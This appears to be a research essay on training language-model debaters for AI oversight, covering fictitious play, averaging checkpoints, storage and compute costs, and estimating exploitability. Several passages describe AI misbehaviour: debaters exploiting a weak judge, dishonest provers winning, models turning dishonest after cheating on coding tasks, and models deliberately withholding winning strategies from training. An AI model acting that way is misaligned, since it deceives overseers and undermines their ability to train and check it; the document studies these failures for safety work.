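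Savcı also tested the methods on board games by training a new opponent against each finished policy. In Connect Four, the new opponent won 43% of games against GARIP and 79% against plain self-play. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, it won 43% against GARIP but only 25% against plain self-play, which had improved steadily during training without cycling. Both games have perfect information, as does a debate with alternating speeches, so a developer can't tell from perfect information alone whether self-play will cycle or whether a reference will help.

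### Optimistic updates without a reference

Optimistic multiplicative weights, which GARIP uses for its learning step, can also work without a reference. It gives more probability to moves with higher total past payoffs, counting the latest payoff a second time as a forecast of the next one. This damps the cycle without changing the game.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the last iterate of this method eventually approaches equilibrium at a steady exponential rate if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. They compared it with five other methods on randomly generated preference games. With 10 responses and exact tables, it converged as predicted in every game. With 100 responses and a neural network, it still did better than the others, although its exploitability was noisy.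 The regularised methods stopped improving at a level that depended on their regularisation strength.

Three of the other methods solve a smaller optimisation problem within each round. They failed to converge even after extensive tuning, possibly because ten gradient steps were too few to solve that problem. They already took 3 to 10 times as long to run, and more steps would have slowed them further.

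Chen, Zhou and colleagues did not have the resources to test a language model. They also assume that every response has positive probability at equilibrium, which is unrealistic for debate because no equilibrium would include a speech of random words that always loses. Even if the assumption held, the guaranteed rate shrinks with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 100 responses, that probability is at most 0.01, so its cube is at most one in a million. With $10^{500}$ possible speeches, the guarantee would be useless. Chen, Zhou and colleagues think their bound is loose, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that this method's last iterate converges arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

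### Playing the running average

Cai and colleagues found a way to turn any method whose average converges into one whose last iterate converges. Each player runs the original learning method privately but plays the running average of its outputs:

1. The learning method proposes a strategy $p_t$.
2. The player plays $\bar p_t=\frac1t\sum_{s\le t}p_s$, and the opponent does the same.
3. The player observes $\bar u_t$, the payoff of each move against the opponent's average.
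4. She calculates what each move would have earned against the opponent's newest private strategy and passes this to the learning method:

$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-(t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}$$

For example, if paper earned 0.30 against the opponent's average after nine rounds and 0.37 after ten, it would have earned $10\times0.37-9\times0.30=1$ against the opponent's tenth private strategy. The learning method therefore receives the same payoffs as if both players had played their private strategies, and it proposes the same sequence. The last strategy played is the average of that sequence. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the exploitability of this last strategy after $T$ rounds falls like $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the number of moves, even though the original method's last iterate may converge very slowly.

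The calculation in step 4 requires linear utilities, meaning that a move's payoff against an average of policies must equal the average of its payoffs against each of them. Debate satisfies this if each side plays the true mixture of its past policies, but not if it plays a network with averaged weights. The method therefore still needs the average in every round. For language models, the developer would have to keep checkpoints of past policies or train a network to imitate their average, as in fictitious play.

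It also magnifies measurement errors. After 300 rounds, an error of one percentage point in an average win rate becomes an error of up to 300 points in $u_t$. Cai and colleagues designed a version for players who see only the result of the move they made. In stage $t$, the players repeat the same strategies for about $d\,t^4$ games to measure the payoffs accurately enough. In stage 300, that is 8.1 billion games for each available move.

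### Ordinary policy gradients against specialised methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network to make successful moves more likely. They are the standard tool for training language models with rewards, but game researchers have often dismissed them for games with hidden information because plain self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues tested three of them, including MMD and the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), against four specialised methods. These were NFSP, R-NaD, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies, and ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

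The five games were a version of liar's dice and four games on a 3×3 board, based on tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each has between 6 and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each, then ran each of the best five ten more times. Across all methods and games, this came to 7,000 runs of ten million steps each. They calculated exploitability exactly, as half the sum for the two players.

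The policy-gradient methods were about equally good and had the lowest exploitability overall. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Direct matches gave similar results.

However, these policy gradient methods added an entropy bonus to plain self-play. The bonus rewards randomness and acts much like a pull towards a uniform reference policy. The best bonus coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while common libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. These low defaults may explain why PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons.

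NFSP's results don't isolate the effect of storing an average in a network. In three of the games, fictitious play with exact tables and exact best responses had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 rounds, compared with about 0.001 or less for a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, so much of NFSP's disadvantage may come from fictitious play being slow. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original NFSP, and preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after ten million steps.

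The result may not carry over to debate. On a 3×3 board, a player who is pulled towards uniform play still chooses among at most nine moves, whereas choosing uniformly among 100,000 tokens produces nonsense. A debater would have to be pulled towards the original language model instead, which brings back the problem that this model rarely makes some good arguments.

Rudolph and colleagues could also choose the settings with the lowest exact exploitability, which took about 30 to 90 seconds to calculate for each policy. In debate, a developer can only train opponents and see how much they win. If those opponents are too weak, a poorly regularised debater could look as good as a well-regularised one.

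## What each method would cost in language-model debate

Whether debate training needs an average strategy depends on which equilibrium the developer wants to reach, and proposals for debate differ on this.

### Equilibria over whole policies

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; at any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases; further training during use keeps that share from growing; and the setting can tolerate that many errors.

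In equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected payoff by switching to a different policy. Exploitability measures how much they could gain by switching. The equilibrium is defined over policies, not over moves in a single debate. A mixture of checkpoints can therefore satisfy it as well as a single network can, because drawing a checkpoint and using it for a whole debate is also a policy.

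But Buhl and colleagues have in mind a single network whose weights converge to an equilibrium policy. As evidence that training has reached at least a local equilibrium, they suggest checking that its returns are diminishing and that the outputs look reasonable. A slow cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors could pass both checks. To argue that the equilibrium is also global, they rely on methods for showing that the debaters have not missed better strategies, and they call the lack of such methods a major gap.

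*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from regret instead, so its guarantee covers average play. The paper treats debate as a repeated game in which each player has $N$ possible speeches. It assumes an oracle that can find the best response to everything the opponent has played so far, which is the same step fictitious play uses. With this oracle alone, no efficient algorithm can avoid regret on the order of $\sqrt N$ in general. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before responding, expected regret after $T$ rounds falls to about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

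That is a huge improvement, but it may not be enough for debate. With $10^{500}$ possible speeches, $\ln N$ is about 1,151. After 200 rounds, the bound on average regret is $\sqrt{1151/200}$, or about 2.4, in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 460,000 rounds, even ignoring constant factors. A run with a few hundred iterates might still come close to equilibrium, but we can't infer that from this theorem.

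Chen, Chen and colleagues also require strategies that a computer can sample from efficiently, since nobody can list $10^{500}$ probabilities. Mixtures of a few simple strategies qualify, and so does a checkpoint mixture. Their experiments used GPT-3.5 without debate training, so they don't test whether play converges.

### A prover who commits first

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. The aim is to defeat obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Bob can respond to such an argument with low probabilities, without finding the flaw.

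Their guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses and commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will see it and play a best response. Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed.

This differs less from fictitious play than it seems to. In a zero-sum game, a leader who commits to a random mixture can secure the Nash equilibrium payoff if the follower sees the mixture but not the move drawn from it. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock loses every game, but she breaks even on average if she commits to choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. Alice's average strategy is therefore a suitable commitment for her.

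The developer can keep less for Bob. His equilibrium strategy is a best response to Alice's, so the developer can train it afresh at the end. Fictitious play still needs Bob's average as Alice's opponent during training, but the developer only has to keep Alice's average afterward. If the two players use separate networks, this halves the number of checkpoints in the final store.

The theory is still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of a stable argument, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot overturn it.

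### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that might make averaging unnecessary. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but she also states which of them are true. If a few mistakes among them could overturn her conclusion too easily, Bob objects and she loses. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities determined by the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on it. After $d$ such steps, a human checks the remaining subclaim.

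Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. In general, his chance at each step is at least $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the limit on how sensitive Alice's argument may be. A debate of $d$ steps therefore catches a wrong answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

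If Alice is honest and correct, she wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's procedure does not depend on what she does. Li, Xun and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, so its players keep changing theirs in response to each other. A debater that has found a dominant strategy does not need to average it with others. Li, Xun and colleagues write that training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much more stable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their results are theoretical and they report no training runs.

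"At least as well" allows ties, which could bring the cycle back. Bob loses to an honest Alice however carefully he checks, so training gives him no reason to keep checking. Once he stops, Alice can lie without losing, so she has no reason to stay honest.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a small example of this problem, in which the same question repeats. Some arguments cannot be refuted, so if we score the responding debater by its worst-case losses, every strategy gets the same score, and always agreeing with the proposed answer counts as optimal. Against a responder that always agrees, the proposing debater has a one-in-four chance of settling permanently on the wrong answer. If the responder always argues for the opposite answer, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the run. The paper recommends scoring by regret, which does not count debates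 that no reply could have won.

A mixture of past opponents would help in a similar way. If Bob sometimes faces older, dishonest versions of Alice, he still benefits from checking. So a developer might still want the average as a training opponent, even if the newest policy is good enough to release.

Honesty may also earn Alice very little extra reward. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, one debate is only guaranteed to catch a wrong answer with probability 1/1,024. A lying Alice might win 99.9% of her debates, compared with 100% for an honest one, and reinforcement learning could easily miss the difference. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would catch the lie with 99% probability. At 5,000 tokens per debate, that is about 24 million tokens for one question.

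### What debate training has done so far

Published experiments with debate training are much smaller than the runs these theories describe. Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only their speeches and quotations. Each debater gave two speeches, and neither saw the other's speech for a turn before giving its own.

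Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then ran two rounds of self-play. In each round, the current model debated a copy of itself on 1,252 questions. It wrote two versions of each speech, and the judge's later confidence showed which was better. Each round produced 7,512 pairs of speeches. After each round, they trained a new adapter on all the pairs so far, starting again from the fine-tuned model.

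They kept only the final model and stored no average strategy, but pooling the data had a similar effect on training. Half of the final model's training pairs came from debates against the fine-tuned model and half from debates against the first self-play model. The final model therefore learned which speeches do well against an equal mixture of the two, as a best response in fictitious play would.

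The final model beat the one from before self-play in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points when the debaters were stronger. Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. All opponents in their tournament were checkpoints from the same training, and nobody trained a new debater to beat the final model, so its exploitability is unknown.

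Two rounds are too few to reveal a cycle, and this game may not have had one. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict. Single-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, led to equally accurate verdicts. If a judge only weighs the evidence on each side, the best speech is the same against every opponent, and the newest policy is as good as any average. Averaging matters when the best argument depends on what the other side says, which is also when debate can improve most on two separate speeches.

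In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator by reinforcement learning on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory as carefully as they could, but the agents did not become truthful. Some learned degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into equilibria in which the debate conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may be unable to find an equilibrium even when that equilibrium has good incentives.

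Averaging might help with only one of these failures. An estimator with an obvious weakness has not learned a best response, and training it longer against a mixture of past provers could remove the weakness. But if an uninformative pair of strategies is an equilibrium, fictitious play can also converge to it. Avoiding that outcome requires different rules or rewards.

### The cost of a hypothetical run

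In a hypothetical run, one 70-billion-parameter model plays both sides, with different prompts. Training produces 200 iterates, and each plays 10,000 debates of 5,000 tokens, for a total of two million debates and ten billion tokens.

At two bytes per parameter, 200 full checkpoints take 28 TB. At four bytes per token, all the transcripts take 40 GB, about 1/700 as much. Even if private reasoning made each debate ten times as long, the transcripts would take 400 GB, still far less than the checkpoints. In Steinberger's poker experiments, by contrast, the saved networks took far less space than the record of play.

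To estimate the compute, a common rule of thumb is 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on one. Generating the debates then takes $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, and one pass of reinforcement learning over them takes

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{10}=4.2\times10^{21}$$

The self-play therefore takes $5.6\times10^{21}$ operations. Training an average-policy network once on all the transcripts takes another $4.2\times10^{21}$. The second figure covers the whole of each transcript because the network has to process the opponent's speeches too, although it learns only from those of the debater it imitates.

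Refitting the network from scratch in every round takes far more computation. The refits process 20,100 rounds' worth of debates, about 100 times as much as one pass over the final record. This takes $4.2\times10^{23}$ operations, 75 times as many as the self-play. Refitting only when the record has grown by a tenth reduces this to at most $4.6\times10^{22}$ operations.

Suppose a processor sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second and costs \$2 an hour, and a terabyte of storage costs \$20 a month. One imitation pass over the transcripts takes 2,900 processor-hours and costs about \$5,800, while refitting in every round costs about \$590,000. Storing the 28 TB of checkpoints costs \$560 a month, so keeping them for half a year costs less than one imitation pass, even though they take up far more space than the transcripts.

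Checkpoints take up disk space, and they also have to be loaded whenever they serve as opponents. In round 200, the learner's 10,000 debates are spread over 199 earlier checkpoints, about 50 debates for each. If every round uses every earlier checkpoint, the run loads checkpoints 19,900 times and reads 2,800 TB. At 10 GB per second, this takes 77 hours, though several machines could share the work. Drawing 20 opponents per round and playing 500 debates against each reduces the reading to about 560 TB, but the learner then trains against a small sample of the average strategy.

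Low-rank adapters reduce both requirements. With the rank-16 adapters from the earlier example, 200 iterates take 34 GB, less than the transcripts, and the shared model takes another 140 GB. At rank 128, which Arnesen and colleagues used, adapters for the same matrices would take 268 GB.

Capping the buffer saves much less. A reservoir of 500,000 debates reduces the record from 40 GB to 10 GB, which hardly matters when the network takes 140 GB. It also reduces the total compute for refitting every round by 56%, but only about 2,500 debates from each iterate remain at the end.

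In the table, storage includes any network needed for play. The compute comes on top of the self-play.

| Method | Storage | Extra compute (operations) | Error in the average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 28 TB | none | none | none |
| All rank-16 adapters | 174 GB | none | none, but the iterates may be weaker | none |
| 20 randomly chosen checkpoints | 2.8 TB | none | sampling error | deleted iterates are lost |
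| All transcripts, one fit at the end | 180 GB | $4.2\times10^{21}$ | imitation error and changing opponents | none between rounds |
| All transcripts, refit every round | 180 GB | $4.2\times10^{23}$ | imitation error and changing opponents | none between rounds |
| 500,000 transcripts, refit every round | 150 GB | $1.8\times10^{23}$ | the same, plus sampling error | none between rounds |
| All transcripts, one network updated every round | 180 GB | $4.2\times10^{21}$ | imitation error and changing opponents | possible in every update |
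| Newest policy and a fixed reference | 280 GB | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | no average; equilibrium of an altered game | possible |

The figure for the continually updated network assumes that each update uses 10,000 debates, drawn evenly from all rounds so far. In round 200, about 50 of them come from the newest iterate. This is the correct share, but 50 debates may be too few for the network to learn what is new about that iterate.

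A single fit at the end cannot supply the opponent during training, so the developer would need another form of the average until then, such as adapters. By keeping the adapters, the developer can also correct for changing opponents by having every iterate play a new set of debates against the same mixture. With 10,000 debates per iterate, generating this set takes another $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, a third as many as the fit itself.

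### Changing the judge partway through

Averaging assumes that the players repeat the same game. In debate, the judge determines the payoffs, and a developer may have good reasons to retrain the judge during a run. For example, if a weak judge believes any critic who condemns the other side's answer strongly enough, the critics will learn to condemn every answer, and the developer will want to fix the judge.

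After the fix, the old iterates remain in the average, although they were trained on a different game. The formula that bounds exploitability by regret no longer applies to the whole run, because it assumes the same payoff function in every round. If the judge changes after round 100 of 200, the earlier iterates have half the weight in a uniform average and a quarter in a linear one. Their share would fall to 5% only at round 2,000 with uniform weights, or at about round 450 with linear weights.

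How much this matters depends on how different the judges are. Arnesen and colleagues also scored their models with GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Across checkpoints, the win rates from the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters, but only 0.51 for models trained to persuade without an opponent, so changing the judge may affect debaters less. But these debaters had only two rounds to learn one judge's habits, and a run of 200 rounds gives debaters many more chances to find its weaknesses.

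Every earlier verdict that the new judge would reverse was a mistake by the new judge's standard. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* analyses how such mistakes affect debaters who are still learning what the judge accepts. In one of its examples, two cooperating debaters can keep their expected number of wrong answers below nine, however long they continue, if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in $k$ rounds on average, they can't keep it below $1.5k$. Each faulty verdict does more damage in harder problems. These results don't cover fictitious play between opponents, but they suggest that a developer should not count on the effects of a few bad verdicts fading over time.

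A developer who has saved checkpoints can have each old iterate debate again in front of the new judge, then give less weight or none to those that no longer belong in the average. Transcripts labelled by round allow the same reweighting before the next refit. A single network that has been updated all along has no separate part to remove, so the developer has to refit it or keep training until the old behaviour fades.

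It may be simplest to start a new average when the judge changes. The old iterates can still serve as extra opponents, so that the debaters don't forget how to answer them.

### Weak and dishonest early debaters

Early iterates raise the average strategy's error rate even if the judge never changes. The first 20 of the 200 iterates have 10% of the weight in a uniform average and about 1% in a linearly weighted one. Suppose they answer half the questions wrong and the later iterates answer 2% wrong. The average strategy is then wrong 6.8% of the time with uniform weights and 2.5% with linear weights.

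Robinson's theorem allows for this because the share of any fixed set of early iterates shrinks as the run continues. After 2,000 rounds, the first 20 would have 1% of the weight even in a uniform average. But each round takes a lot of compute for a language model, so the choice of averaging weights matters more than in a small game.

The developer can keep the early iterates as training opponents but leave them out of the released mixture. They may be valuable as opponents because they use dishonest tricks that later debaters must still be able to answer. Leaving them out of the mixture is safer, and it barely changes the average if the weights are linear.

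An average-policy network makes this separation harder. To serve as the training opponent, it must learn the dishonest arguments along with the honest ones, and both then depend on the same parameters. Li, Xun and colleagues mention models that became dishonest in unrelated settings after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Nobody has shown that imitating dishonest debates has this effect, but a developer who releases a network trained on them would have to check for it. In a checkpoint mixture, a dishonest checkpoint can't affect how the others behave.

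### Releasing a mixture of debaters

If developers release a checkpoint mixture, a randomly chosen debater answers each question, so two people who ask the same thing may get different answers. If checkpoints with 70% of the weight give one answer and the rest give another, two independent draws disagree 42% of the time.

Testing also becomes harder. With uniform weights, each of the 200 checkpoints answers 0.5% of the questions. If one checkpoint is badly flawed, a 100-question test of the mixture has a 61% chance of never using it, while a service that answers a million questions daily would use it 5,000 times a day. The developer therefore has to run each safety test 200 times, once on each checkpoint.

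The safety case of Buhl and colleagues depends on how many harmful actions it takes to cause an unacceptable outcome, and a mixture can concentrate errors in a few runs. In their example, an agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in that time and 100 bad ones would cause serious harm. If a single policy errs independently in 1% of its actions, it makes about ten errors per run and will practically never reach 100. If the errors all come from two checkpoints out of 200 that always act badly, the overall error rate is still 1%, but one run in a hundred consists entirely of bad actions.

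Drawing a new checkpoint for every action would spread out the errors. In most games this would break the average strategy, because a player must use the same checkpoint for the whole game. In this proposal, each action has its own debate, so the agent can use a new draw for each one. The same applies to the final check on the agent's work, in which Buhl and colleagues would debate the finished paper several times and accept it only if it passes every time. Suppose there are five debates, 10% of the weight belongs to checkpoints that would let a false paper through, and the other checkpoints always catch the error. With a single draw for all five debates, the false paper would pass 10% of the time. With a separate draw for each debate, it would pass once in 100,000 times.

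A developer could also have several checkpoints answer a question and take a majority vote. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers from the mixture is wrong, a vote of the whole mixture is wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the questions, because at least half the weight must be wrong whenever the vote is. In practice the vote may be wrong far less often. But it always gives the same answer to a given question, so it is not the average strategy, and the convergence theorem does not cover it against an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

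Averaging also conflicts with the plan to keep training during use. Buhl and colleagues want every answer and action to go through debate, with frequent retraining, so that the model adapts to new kinds of questions. This works well if the newest model is the one in use. But when a corrected model is added to a uniform average of 200 iterates, it gets a weight of 1/201. Corrected models give half the answers only after another 200 rounds, or 83 with linear weights. To fix mistakes quickly, the developer would have to give recent iterates much more weight than fictitious play allows.

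Keeping all 200 full checkpoints loaded to serve the mixture takes 28 TB of processor memory, compared with 174 GB for the adapters and their shared model. A single average-policy network takes 140 GB and needs only one set of tests, but it also has imitation errors, which a low training loss may not reveal.

### Estimating exploitability with trained opponents

To estimate exploitability in debate, the developer has to freeze each side's strategy and train a new opponent against it. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar test for another purpose. They would freeze Alice and continue to train Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall much, this is evidence that she was not holding back good strategies during training.

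Suppose each new opponent trains for the equivalent of 20 rounds, or 200,000 debates. Generating these debates and training on them takes $5.6\times10^{20}$ operations. Testing both sides takes twice that, a fifth of the operations in the whole self-play run. Repeating the test every 20 rounds therefore takes twice as much compute as self-play. Measuring the win rates takes little compute by comparison, since 10,000 debates are enough to estimate them to within about one percentage point.

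Searching for good replies without any training takes even less compute. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a debater writes several candidate speeches and uses the best. The researchers can give either side more attempts than the other to measure how much each gains from a stronger search. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, just ten attempts raised accuracy by 20 to 40% and sometimes let a debater exploit the judge.

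This method could rule out the worst strategies before the developer trains an opponent. But it can't find many strategies that the model rarely uses. Choosing the best of ten speeches multiplies the probability of any particular speech by at most ten, so a trick that appears once in 10,000 speeches would still appear at most once in 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make the model use the same trick routinely once it has turned up in training.

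Either test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which may be far too low if the opponent holds back. Buhl and colleagues worry about models that avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The test opponent usually starts from the same model as the debaters, so it may share this tendency. If it does, the measured exploitability will be low whether the developer has stored the average as checkpoints, transcripts or a single network. A developer can reduce this risk by using an opponent from a different family of models, or by first planting a known weakness in a debater and checking that the opponent finds it.
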